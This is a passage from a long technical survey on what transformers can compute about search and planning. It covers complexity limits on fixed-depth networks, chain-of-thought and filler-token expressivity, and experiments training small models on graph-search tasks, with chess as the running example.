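The proof relies on games that can last exponentially many moves. In real chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. With a similar limit that grows polynomially with *n*, games have polynomial length and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, as Storer showed in 1983. PSPACE is the class of problems that programs can solve with polynomial memory. A program can search such a game one line at a time, as Stockfish does, and needs to store only the current line.

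This version gives a sharper contrast between what is proved about shallow networks and what is proved about other programs. Another classical theorem is that polynomial memory is strictly more powerful than logarithmic memory, so PSPACE is larger than L. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, so uniform constant-depth transformers cannot solve length-limited chess. Whether polynomial-time programs in general can solve it is still open, because nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, though most researchers expect that they can't.

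Both results require the transformer to be uniform. In practice, a developer who wanted to play on a larger board would probably train a new network, with new weights and more width. Non-uniform TC0 describes this better, but the proofs don't apply to it. *TC0 wires* treats it as an open question whether non-uniform TC0 circuits can solve every problem in EXPTIME. So nobody has ruled out that each board size has its own shallow network of polynomial width that plays perfectly, though hardly anyone believes such networks exist.

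### Adding layers as the input grows

Even if a few layers are not enough for graph reachability, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the number of layers needs to grow only like log *n*.

The cup problem shows why. A person would follow the ball through 16 swaps one at a time. A parallel machine can instead combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements of the five cups, which leaves eight rearrangements, then combine those in pairs to leave four, then two, then one. Four rounds replace 16 steps, and doubling the list adds only one round. This works because the machine can describe any rearrangement of five cups in the same small space, no matter how many swaps produced it. The same method recognises every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading.

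For graph reachability, the rounds follow the same doubling as Ma and Sojoudi's construction. Write *R*ᵢ(*u*,*v*) for the statement that a path of at most 2^*i* steps leads from *u* to *v*. Then

*R*ᵢ₊₁(*u*,*v*) is true if, for some node *w*, both *R*ᵢ(*u*,*w*) and *R*ᵢ(*w*,*v*) are true.

If each node counts as reaching itself, *k* rounds cover all paths of up to 2^*k* steps. A shortest path in a graph of *n* nodes has at most *n* − 1 steps, so log₂ *n* rounds are enough to determine which nodes can reach which others.

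A round may take more than one layer. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. Both figures fit a formula of 18 layers plus two for each doubling of the number of nodes. For regular languages, they calculate that 32 layers handle strings of up to 107 tokens and 80 layers handle about 440,000. A graph of 2.1 billion nodes has over 10¹⁸ possible links, so the input would be too large for any computer long before 80 layers stopped being enough.

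By that count, BT4's 15 layers would be too few even to begin, while Ma and Sojoudi's construction covers 4,097 steps with 15. The counts differ because Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for graphs of every size and repeat the same two layers as often as needed, whereas Ma and Sojoudi let the vectors grow with the graph. Much of the overhead in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction comes from setting up this repetition with fixed weights. Neither number is a limit on what a 15-layer transformer could do.

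Extra width does not have the same effect. If the number of layers stays fixed and the vectors widen by any polynomial amount, the corresponding circuit still has constant depth and polynomial size, so the network is still in TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a network of fixed depth therefore needs superpolynomial width for these tasks, meaning width that eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need two more layers to go from 128 nodes to 256. In their training experiments on regular languages, the depth networks needed to learn the task grew roughly with log *n*, consistent with the theory.

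These methods help with one player. Doubling is harder with an opponent, because White alone cannot choose where a line ends. From position A, White might be able to force the game into either B or C, with Black choosing which, or by a different plan into either B or D. A complete record for A would have to list all such sets of positions, and *n* positions have 2^*n* possible sets, so combining two records is no longer a small step. This is consistent with two-player games on graphs being complete for P. If logarithmic depth were enough for them, every polynomial-time program could run in a small number of parallel steps, which most researchers do not believe.

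Written-out game trees are the exception. If every position before the end has at least two moves and all lines have the same length, the number of plies is at most the logarithm of the number of end positions. A network could then process one ply per round, and logarithmic depth would be enough without any doubling. The depth can be this small relative to the input because the input already contains the whole tree.

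### A bound on composing functions

In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit on decoders without relying on any unproved conjecture. Decoders are the type of transformer used in language models, and each position in them can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The task is to compose functions, each given in the input as a table, by looking up a value in one table, using the result to look up a value in the next, and so on. For any fixed *k*, a decoder with *k* layers can compose *k* functions over an input of *n* tokens only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. With *k* + 1 layers, an exponentially smaller width is enough.

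The proof counts how much information can move between positions. In each layer, a position receives only as many bits as its attention heads can deliver. A narrow vector cannot hold a summary of a whole table, so the network cannot prepare for every value that an earlier lookup might return. It needs another layer for the next lookup once that value is available. The usual shortcut is to merge neighbouring tables, as with the cup swaps, but this can require an earlier position to read from a later one, which a decoder does not allow. Chen, Peng and Wu show that an encoder, which is a transformer without that restriction, can solve one of the tasks that are hard for decoders, using exponentially fewer layers than a decoder needs.

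This is the closest the theory comes to confirming the simple rule of one step per layer. But it applies to networks whose vectors are narrow compared with the length of the input, and some real language models have wider vectors. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers each, and its input can have at most 2,048 tokens. The minimum width in the theorem is *n* to a power below one, which is less than 2,048 at that length, so the theorem does not rule out anything GPT-3 might do.

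It also does not apply to Leela's network, which is an encoder. A similar theorem for encoders would be much harder to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that such a theorem would also give new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit on which the standard proof methods fail, and that these bounds would themselves be a breakthrough.

### Back to 64 squares

On the ordinary board, *n* is always 8. The theorems imply that a network with a fixed number of layers must fail at some board size, but they don't identify that size. The proofs also don't provide a limit on how many plies a 15-layer network can look ahead.

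The theorems also concern the worst case. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess is hard by constructing positions in which play simulates a game on logical formulas. These positions need not resemble those that arise in games from the normal starting position.

Playing well is also easier than the task in the proofs, which is to decide correctly whether White can force a win. A player only needs to choose a move, and a mistaken evaluation does no harm if the best move still ranks first. Even the second-best move often leaves the result unchanged. Amortised evaluation benefits from this tolerance for error, and worst-case theorems do not limit how much it can benefit.

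Some theorems do cover approximate answers. *TC0 wires* describes one by Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan, which shows that constant-depth threshold circuits with only slightly more than *n* wires can compute parity correctly on hardly more than half of all inputs. The proof relies on the inputs being random strings of bits. Positions from real games have no such simple description, which leaves little basis for proving that shallow networks must often choose bad moves in them.

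## What is proved about written steps and repeated layers

The limits on fixed-depth networks apply to a single forward pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token, and a looped transformer applies the same layers many times within one pass. Both can perform longer chains of dependent steps than the number of layers alone would allow. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much each method adds.

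### How a written token adds depth

Only a written token carries information from the top layer back to the first. In a four-layer network, the first token can hold a result that took four layers to compute, and the pass that produces the second token can apply four more layers to it. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, depth limits the number of serial computations in a direct answer, while *T* written steps raise that number to *T*.

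A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits back into the model, while the vector that produced it may hold thousands of numbers. But attention keeps the earlier vectors available, so the token only has to record the decision that the next step depends on.

Suppose a network has to find out whether node F can be reached from node A, and the input lists five links: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. It follows one rule. It looks at the last node written and writes a node that this one links to and that is not yet in the text. If there is none, it writes the node from which it first arrived. Starting from A, the text becomes

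A B D B A C E F

No link leaves D, so the network goes back to B, finds nothing new there, returns to A and tries C. Each of the seven new tokens requires only a lookup in the list of links and a check against the text so far, which a few layers can do. A larger graph makes the text longer but doesn't change the rule. This is a search even under Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition, because both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the network has found. It also counters Lunt's objection that a network cannot backtrack.

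### How many steps it takes

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved most of the results in this table.

| Number of written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
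| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, including the cup problem |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also graph reachability |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The 2023 paper placed chains of logarithmic length inside the class L, and Li and colleagues later tightened this to TC0. The tighter bound holds because there are so few short chains. With a vocabulary of two symbols and an input of 1,024 tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten steps. A shallow circuit can test them all at once by checking whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

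With *n* steps, a model can follow the ball through a list of swaps by writing down its position after each one. If TC0 differs from NC1, as conjectured, the model cannot answer directly for long lists. For networks that store each number in a constant number of bits, this limit holds without the conjecture. Li and colleagues show that such networks can solve only problems in AC0 when they answer directly, and the cup problem is provably outside AC0.

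The last row of the table comes from simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the network adds up the recorded moves and attends to the latest token that records a write at that position, so it never has to copy out the tape. Conversely, an ordinary program can reproduce *t* written steps in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so a chain of polynomial length cannot solve problems outside P.

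A polynomially long chain of written steps is therefore enough to decide who wins a two-player game on a given graph. Log *n* layers are probably too few for this problem.

These constructions use idealised attention and numbers whose precision grows with the input. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) obtain a similar simulation with ordinary attention and rounded numbers, but the number of layers and the vector size grow with the logarithm of the running time. They estimate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

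### Filler tokens

A chain of thought might help partly because it gives the model more positions to compute in, whatever the model writes there. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with filler tokens, which were rows of dots between the question and the answer. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero. At each dot, the model can add one pair of items, then check in the next layer for a third item that completes the sum. A model with four layers and 34 million parameters learned the task perfectly with dots but did poorly on long lists without them.

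Filler tokens such as dots are the same whatever the network computes, so it can process them all at once, without feeding anything from its last layer back to its first. They make the corresponding circuit larger but not deeper, so a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens is still in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that such a transformer can solve every problem in TC0, so the match is exact. London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, construct a transformer that simulates a circuit, using one filler token for each gate and wire and two transformer layers for each layer of gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind hold across several types of attention and vector sizes, as long as the network has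 enough memory to identify individual positions.

Filler tokens would make it easier to search chess positions in a single pass, because the network could reuse one evaluator. A network that evaluates 35 moves at one token position needs 35 copies of its evaluator, but with 35 dots it can use the same weights to evaluate one move at each dot. A two-ply search of 1,225 lines would need 1,225 dots. Dots suit plain minimax better than alpha-beta, because alpha-beta needs layers to decide what to examine next, and dots don't add layers.

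Earlier language models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports modest gains in newer models. On 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because a decoder cannot use the question when processing tokens that come before it.

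### Repeated layers

Looping a transformer's layers adds depth directly. Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding shows that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens and about (log *n*)^*d* repetitions of its layers solves exactly the problems in TC^*d*, the class for threshold circuits of that depth. Together, these classes form NC, which contains the problems a parallel machine can solve very quickly with a polynomial number of processors. Most researchers believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, transformers with this much looping cannot solve two-player games on graphs.

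The log-depth method for graph reachability uses both filler and loops. Merrill and Sabharwal assign a filler position to every triple of nodes *i*, *k* and *j*, where the network checks whether *i* reaches *k* and *k* reaches *j*. A graph of 128 nodes needs seven repetitions but about 2.1 million filler positions.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare loops with written steps by treating a computation as a network of operations, some of which depend on the results of others. A loop can perform all the operations on one level together, so it needs one repetition per level, while a chain of thought needs one token per operation. Shannon's small tree has nine evaluations, three comparisons for Black and one for White. If each counts as one operation, a chain of thought needs 13 tokens and a loop needs three repetitions. With 35 moves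 at each of four plies, a chain of thought needs about 1.54 million tokens and a loop needs five repetitions, but the loop must have room for 1.5 million end positions at once.

Those token counts assume that the model writes out the whole tree. A written search can also prune the tree, and alpha-beta at its best evaluates only 2,449 of the end positions. Written steps have another advantage when the model picks its tokens at random. Xu and Sato prove, under standard assumptions, that such a chain of thought can estimate the number of solutions to some problems whose solutions a deterministic loop cannot count exactly.

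A repetition also takes more computation than a written step, because it recomputes the vectors at every position, while a written step computes only one new position and reuses stored results for the rest. Xu and Sato argue that each written step still takes about as long as a repetition, because reading the stored results leaves much of the hardware idle.

### One long chain or many short ones

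With a fixed number of tokens, a developer can have a model write one long chain of reasoning, or write many short ones and take a vote. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a graph problem. Only one of two target nodes is connected to a starting node, and the model must identify which, so guessing is right half the time.

One chain of polynomial length can solve this problem. If TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely better than guessing. The short chains can run in parallel, and the vote is a majority gate, so the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit.

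The paper's exponential gap rests on a stronger assumption, that each written step reveals only the neighbours of one node the search has already found. The graph is a row of junctions, each joined to the next by a short path and a path twice as long, and nothing at a junction shows which is which. A search that guesses at each junction walks about one and a half times the shortest route. If a chain can be only 20% longer than the shortest route, its chance of a correct answer with *d* junctions is at most 1/2 + exp(−0.03*d*), which is 50.25% for 200 junctions. The number of these chains needed to reach a reliable answer by voting grows exponentially with *d*, while a single chain a little over twice as long as the shortest route almost always succeeds.

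Experiments showed the same pattern. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer models on graphs of this type, with dead ends added. On the largest of these graphs, a model trained to write out its whole search always found a valid route. A model trained to write only shortest paths never did, so it performed about as well as guessing at every junction, which succeeds once in 768 tries on average. In language models with 32 billion parameters, voting helped only once each chain was roughly a thousand tokens long. Beyond a certain length, spending tokens on more votes helped more than making each chain longer.

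No one has proved that the one-node-per-step assumption holds for transformers. A network with more layers might compute past the next junction before it writes, which would reduce the advantage of the long chain.

### Chains with summaries

A long chain also fills the model's context, the text it can attend to. One remedy is for the model to periodically write a summary of its current state and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine this way. The total number of tokens grows with the machine's running time, but the context only has to grow with the memory the machine uses. Each summary takes about as many tokens as the memory it records, so the model writes one only after a comparable number of ordinary steps.

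Depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another, benefits most because it only has to store the current line and the untried moves along it.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested the idea on Sudoku, training small transformers to imitate a backtracking solver. Models with six layers learned the method when they wrote a summary after every 512 tokens. Without summaries, models of the same size failed on puzzles that needed long chains, even when training included chains of that length. Adding two layers fixed this, but using more precise numbers did not. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles needing up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of a random test sample. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each.

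### Depth-first search with two layers

The example with nodes A to F left open how many layers each step needs. Ma and Sojoudi showed in November 2026 that two layers are enough for an efficient implementation but one is not.

A single layer has difficulty because the input gives each link as two separate tokens, the source and the target. These tokens have not yet been combined, so the layer cannot simply look up the target for a given source. It would have to send information about all the links to the final position at once. On a dense graph of *N* nodes, this requires a layer whose size (attention heads × vector length × bits per number) grows like *N*². With two layers, a size of about *N* log *N* is enough.

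In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies each token into the position after it, so each link's target also carries its source, and each node in the written text carries the node before it. The second layer has two attention heads. One finds the links that leave the current node and cancels any target already in the text. The other finds the node to go back to by adding the nodes the search entered the current node from and subtracting the nodes it left for. After A B D B, for example, the search has entered B from A and D and left it once for D, so D cancels and A remains. The first head's scores are higher, so the network goes back only when there is no new node to visit.

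Further layers let the network look ahead before it writes. With three layers, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour is within one link of the target, and each additional layer doubles that distance. If a neighbour is close enough, the network moves there; otherwise it takes the first unvisited neighbour, as before.

| Layers | Links checked beyond each neighbour | Text written after A |
|---|---|---|
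| 2 | None | B D B A C E F |
| 3 | 1 | B D B A C E F |
| 4 | 2 | C E F |

F is two links from C, so the four-layer network chooses C immediately and writes three tokens instead of seven. The third layer saves no tokens here because the target is still too far away when the network makes its one important choice.

The check gives only a yes or no, so a neighbour four links from the target and a neighbour one link away may both pass. The network then takes whichever comes first in its fixed order. Ma and Sojoudi therefore do not claim that it finds shortest paths, or that doubling the distance makes the search much faster in the worst case.

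For a graph of 128 nodes, the two-layer network writes at most 254 tokens, or 508 layers run one after another, because it enters and leaves each node other than the start at most once. Merrill and Sabharwal's log-depth network decides whether a path exists in 32 layers without writing anything, but it needs 2.1 million filler positions. Writing out the steps therefore requires fewer positions and a shallower network, but takes longer.

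The look-ahead construction also lets every position attend to every other, which a language model does not allow. Merrill and Sabharwal's work on padding shows that a decoder can still imitate an unrestricted network of the same depth if it has one block of filler tokens for each layer, with each block the same length as the input.

### Whether training finds these networks

Most of these theorems show only that suitable parameters exist. Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to use dots only when training also included chains that split the task into independent parts. Models did not learn to use them from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning.

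Ma and Sojoudi provide one of two partial exceptions. They prove that training leads the second layer of their network to the depth-first method, and that the trained network works on every graph of the same size. But they set the first layer by hand, fix some of the second layer's weights, choose the starting values carefully and train on one specially designed graph with its nodes renamed.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to solve NC1-complete problems by writing out steps. On problems like the one with the cups, the trained model can handle lists longer than those in its training, but only by a constant factor. Training it repeatedly on its own written steps can then double that length each round, up to a maximum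 set by the size of the model.

### Searches that are too long to write

An exponential search still takes exponentially many written steps. A program can reproduce *t* written steps in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so a problem that takes every program at least 2^*n* steps needs about 2^(*n*/2) tokens or more. Generalised chess is provably outside P, so no chain of polynomial length can solve it on boards of every size. Summaries shorten the context but not the total number of tokens written. If a game is limited to a polynomial number of moves, a model with summaries could search it exhaustively within a context of polynomial size, but it would still write exponentially many tokens.

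On the ordinary board, a six-ply search with 35 moves per position has 85,749 end positions to evaluate even when alpha-beta prunes as much as it can. A model that evaluates them one at a time would write at least one token for each. At that rate, matching one second of Stockfish's search on the fastest hardware would take more than 500 million tokens.

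## Experiments that train networks to search in one pass

Artificial search problems are better than chess for testing whether training produces a network that searches. A program can generate new examples throughout training, so a failure cannot be due to a lack of data. If an algorithm for the problem is also known to fit within the network's layers, the failure cannot be due to the architecture either. The remaining possible causes are the training signal and the optimisation.

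### Learning to find a path

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs whose one-way links never form a loop. The input lists the links in random order and specifies a start node and a goal. In one forward pass, the network must output the next node on a path to the goal.

Difficulty was measured by look-ahead, the number of steps the network must follow from the start before it can distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the look-ahead is only two.

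Random graphs are poor training data because most need a look-ahead of only one or two steps. In random graphs of 41 nodes, a look-ahead of more than six is extremely rare. Saparov and colleagues therefore built "balanced" graphs in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common. They began with a chain from the start to the goal and attached other chains to the start, each as long as the first or one link longer, so that a branch's length did not reveal whether it led to the goal. The start would still have been the only node without an incoming link, so they added a chain leading into it. Then they added more nodes with random links and shuffled all the labels.

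A six-layer network with one attention head per layer learned the task from 883 million balanced examples. It was nearly perfect on new graphs at every look-ahead up to 20, including graphs generated by the other methods. An identical network trained on plain random graphs did poorly even at a look-ahead of five, which was rare in its training data. When the balanced training examples had look-aheads of at most 12, the network could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

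### How the trained network solves it

To find out what the network had learned, Saparov and colleagues worked backwards from its answer. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero or to a large value and noted which changes made the network less confident in its answer. They then did the same in the earlier layers, looking for weights that affected either the answer or the important attention steps in the last layer.

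Next they tested what information each important step relied on by replacing one node's label in the input with an unused label and checking whether the match between query and key changed. If it did, the vectors at that point held information about that node. They then connected these steps to map how information travelled from the list of links to the answer.

The maps suggested a method that the researchers call path merging. Each node's vector records a set of nodes that can be reached from it or, in some cases, a set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, attention merges a node's set with the set of a node already in it. The network does this for all nodes at once, so a set can double in size with each layer, as in the path-doubling theorems. The researchers examined 2,000 inputs and found that the trained networks used this method for nearly all of their answers, but they did not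 find it in an untrained network.

So training can produce a search within one forward pass, at least in the looser sense of following several continuations and comparing where they lead. The network does not explore promising branches first. It also merges inefficiently, often joining smaller sets than the largest available. It had more layers than its training graphs required, so it could solve them without merging more efficiently. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why the network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 failed beyond 14.

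### Why larger graphs stayed hard

In the next experiment, Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers and made the graphs larger. For each maximum graph size, they started 14 training runs from different random parameters and counted how many reached 99.5% accuracy within 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero.

If each layer doubles the number of steps covered, eight layers could in principle cover 256 steps, far more than these graphs need, and every run received new examples throughout training. Some runs succeeded while others with the same architecture and kind of data failed. The most likely problem is therefore optimisation, meaning that a solution exists but training often does not reach it. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, since the earlier six-layer network had seen almost four times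 as many examples.

Making the networks wider did not help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks more quickly reached a plateau at a loss of about 1 (a probability of roughly 37% for the right node), but they showed no consistent advantage in getting past it. Extra width gives a network more room to store reachable sets, but a small network had already managed graphs of 41 nodes, so these networks already had enough room. Decoders, which cannot attend to later positions, had the same trouble. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, or training that moves from easy graphs to hard ones, would do better.

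They also let networks write out a depth-first search, predicting one visited node at a time. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two can suffice. Larger graphs still took longer to learn. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so the total was no lower. The results were similar when the network alternated between choosing a visited node and naming one of its unvisited neighbours.

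### How correct answers can hide the first choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks easier. In a path-star graph, several separate arms lead out from a start node, and the model must write the arm that ends at a given goal. Suppose the links, in shuffled order, are

Q→R, S→K, L→M, S→P, K→L, P→Q

with start S and goal R. The answer is S P Q R. The only real choice is between K and P, and a model can make it by working backwards from R to Q to P.

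Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. At each token of the answer, training supplies the correct tokens before it and adjusts the model to predict the next one. Given S, the model has to learn three predictions:

| Correct answer so far | Next token | What looking up the last node's links gives |
|---|---|---|
| S | P | K or P |
| S P | Q | Q |
| S P Q | R | R |

The last two predictions need only a lookup in the list of links. The model doesn't have to use the goal, because the correct answer so far has already put it on the right arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The model could have learned to trace the arm backwards from predicting Q and R, but once it has learned the lookup, it learns nothing more from them, and the only remaining error is in the first choice.

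Learning to trace the whole arm from that one token is hard because the model must get several steps right in a row. If any step is wrong, the model ends up at an unrelated node and does no better than guessing, even if the other steps are right. If training had to choose among ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would improve the model's predictions. This argument assumes that the steps must be learned separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a model inclined to repeat one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

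Their experiments used 200,000 training graphs for each shape. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on new graphs of the same shape. Arm lengths include the start node.

| Arms × length | Guessing | Ordinary training | First node only | Answer reversed | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 × 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
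| 5 × 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 × 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 × 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Except on the 20-arm graphs, when given a random first node, it almost always followed that node's arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way.

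Training on the first node alone also failed, so the cheat hurts training by removing supervision that could have helped, not by distracting the model. Reversing the answer makes the task easy, because the model then starts at the goal and each node has only one node leading to it.

The last column bears most directly on search in one pass. Here the researchers replaced the answer tokens in the model's input with identical blanks, but still trained it to predict the whole path. The model could no longer look up the next node from the previous one. It learned the task on three of the five shapes, and the nodes nearest the goal became accurate first, as expected if it was working backwards. To name the first node, it must have traced the arm internally before producing any of the path. The architecture that had failed under ordinary training could therefore learn the task on these shapes, but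 the failures on the other two show that preventing the lookup is not always enough.

### Changing what the network learns from

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and proved that transformers, including decoders, can express a solution. In a transformer that can attend in both directions, the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with arm length. When the input kept each arm's links together and gave the question first, a small decoder learned the task in every trial with up to five arms. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from piecing together an arm from shuffled links.

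In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), decoders with eight layers saw new graphs throughout training and still failed on the original task. Several changes made small versions learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens during training
- asking for a node partway along the arm instead of always its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
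- training on trees and testing on stars
- predicting all the remaining nodes of the path, ranked by how soon they come

Some of these changes still let the model cheat by looking up every node after the first. One such change puts the goal sometimes two links from the start and sometimes five. This gives the model easy cases in which the first choice needs only a short trace, and it can build on these to learn longer ones. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is missing smaller versions of itself. This also explains why Saparov and colleagues had more success, since their graphs included every look-ahead from short to long.

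In one variant, the model had to list the first and last nodes of every arm as pairs before answering. Given one end of an arm, it only had to follow links to the other end, without choosing between arms. It learned the task in just 4 of 80 trials, so tracing a path internally seems harder to learn than choosing between paths that have already been traced.

Other researchers changed the training objective. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with a model trained to predict hidden tokens in any order. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained eight-layer models to predict how soon each token would appear as well as which came next. On graphs with five arms of length five, only this method reached perfect accuracy among those tested, and predicting several future tokens at once failed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn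 Compact World Models* (2025), a model solved nearly 100% of problems on every star shape tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted future nodes into the training text as subgoals, and a model that generated its own subgoals could solve graphs with two arms of length ten.

These results weaken the original case against next-token prediction, because ordinary teacher forcing can teach the task if the examples vary in the right way. But a model can still fit its training data perfectly without learning the one decision that requires looking ahead. A similar problem arises when a language model is trained on written chess games. Once a knight sacrifice appears in the text, the forced recapture and the mate are much easier to predict than the sacrifice was.

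### Telling the causes of failure apart

A network can fail at these tasks because it has too few layers, because it learns a shortcut that gets most of the reward, or because training does not find a solution that exists. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show how the first two causes can combine.

Ye and colleagues train networks to take a graph with two-way links and predict which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. In a simplified transformer, the distance covered can triple with each layer. Suppose every node has a record of all nodes within *r* links. Attention can match two nodes up to 2*r* links apart, because their records overlap, and copy one node's record to the other, which extends its reach to 3*r* links. With *L* layers, the network can therefore handle distances of up to 3^*L* links, and Ye and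 colleagues prove that it can go no further if its weights are not negative. Trained networks matched this closely, with over 99% accuracy up to 9 links for two layers and up to 27 for three, but neither was reliable beyond that.

An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes scored almost perfectly on similar graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains, it scored close to zero, even though no connected pair was more than nine links apart. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut in which the network classified two nodes as connected if both had many links.

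The network learned this shortcut because some training graphs contained connected pairs more than nine links apart. A two-layer network cannot trace paths that long, so it could only get those pairs right by guessing from the number of links. When the researchers removed those graphs, the same network learned to follow paths and handled the separate chains. In other tests, training without the longest distances the network could manage also hurt its performance, because it failed to extend its method to them.

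A network with too few layers fails abruptly beyond a certain distance. A network that relies on a shortcut scores well on familiar graphs, but its scores drop sharply on graphs where the shortcut misleads. If the problem is optimisation, otherwise identical networks succeed or fail depending on their random starting parameters, as in Saparov and colleagues' experiments.

A deeper network can do better than a shallower one even when the shallower one has enough layers to solve the task. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, a six-layer transformer without the decoder's restriction learned the five-arm task in one of 11 trials, while a deeper version learned it every time. Six layers were evidently enough to represent a solution, and adding more made it easier for training to find one.

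### How far graphs stand in for chess

The graphs in these experiments are small. Saparov and colleagues' had at most a few dozen nodes and Ye and colleagues' largest had 64, whereas a two-ply chess tree with 35 moves per position has 1,261. Frydenlund found that none of the methods in the 2025 paper kept working as arms became longer or more numerous. Like Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the graph tasks are also simpler than chess because the input lists every link and there is no opponent.

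The tasks deliberately exclude amortised evaluation. Their node labels are random, so nothing about a node suggests whether it leads to the goal. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star graphs because a model must plan a known number of steps to score well on them. In chess, by contrast, an exposed king or an undefended queen is strong evidence of what will happen next. Such patterns remain useful in new positions, so they are not just a flaw in the training data. Training favours search in a chess network only where relying on these patterns causes errors that looking ahead would correct.

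Success or failure on shuffled graphs therefore does not show whether a chess network looks ahead. Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a substitute for search in general, partly because meaningful patterns could make paths much easier to reconstruct.

Chess may even be easier to learn from in one respect, because its positions include mates in one, two and three, and the shorter problems can prepare a network for the longer ones. A network like Leela's predicts one move from each board, with no earlier answer tokens to copy from. This resembles the "first node only" training that failed on path-star graphs, but there every problem of a given shape required a trace of the same length. It is less certain how often ordinary chess games supply the longer problems, and Saparov and colleagues' experiments with random graphs show the effect of training on too few of them.

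## Experiments with written search and repeated layers

Saparov and colleagues found that training networks to search in one forward pass became unreliable as graphs grew. Researchers have also trained networks to write out their search or run the same layers repeatedly, both of which allow more serial computation. In most experiments with written search, the network imitates the recorded steps of an existing algorithm. Networks with repeated layers are usually trained only on problems and correct answers, so training has to find a method. Their successes are therefore stronger evidence of what training can discover, but the method is harder to identify.

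### Copying the A* algorithm

A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. In a maze, it keeps a list of squares that it has discovered but not yet explored. For each square, it adds up the steps from the start and the estimated steps left to the goal, and it always explores the square with the lowest total next. The estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

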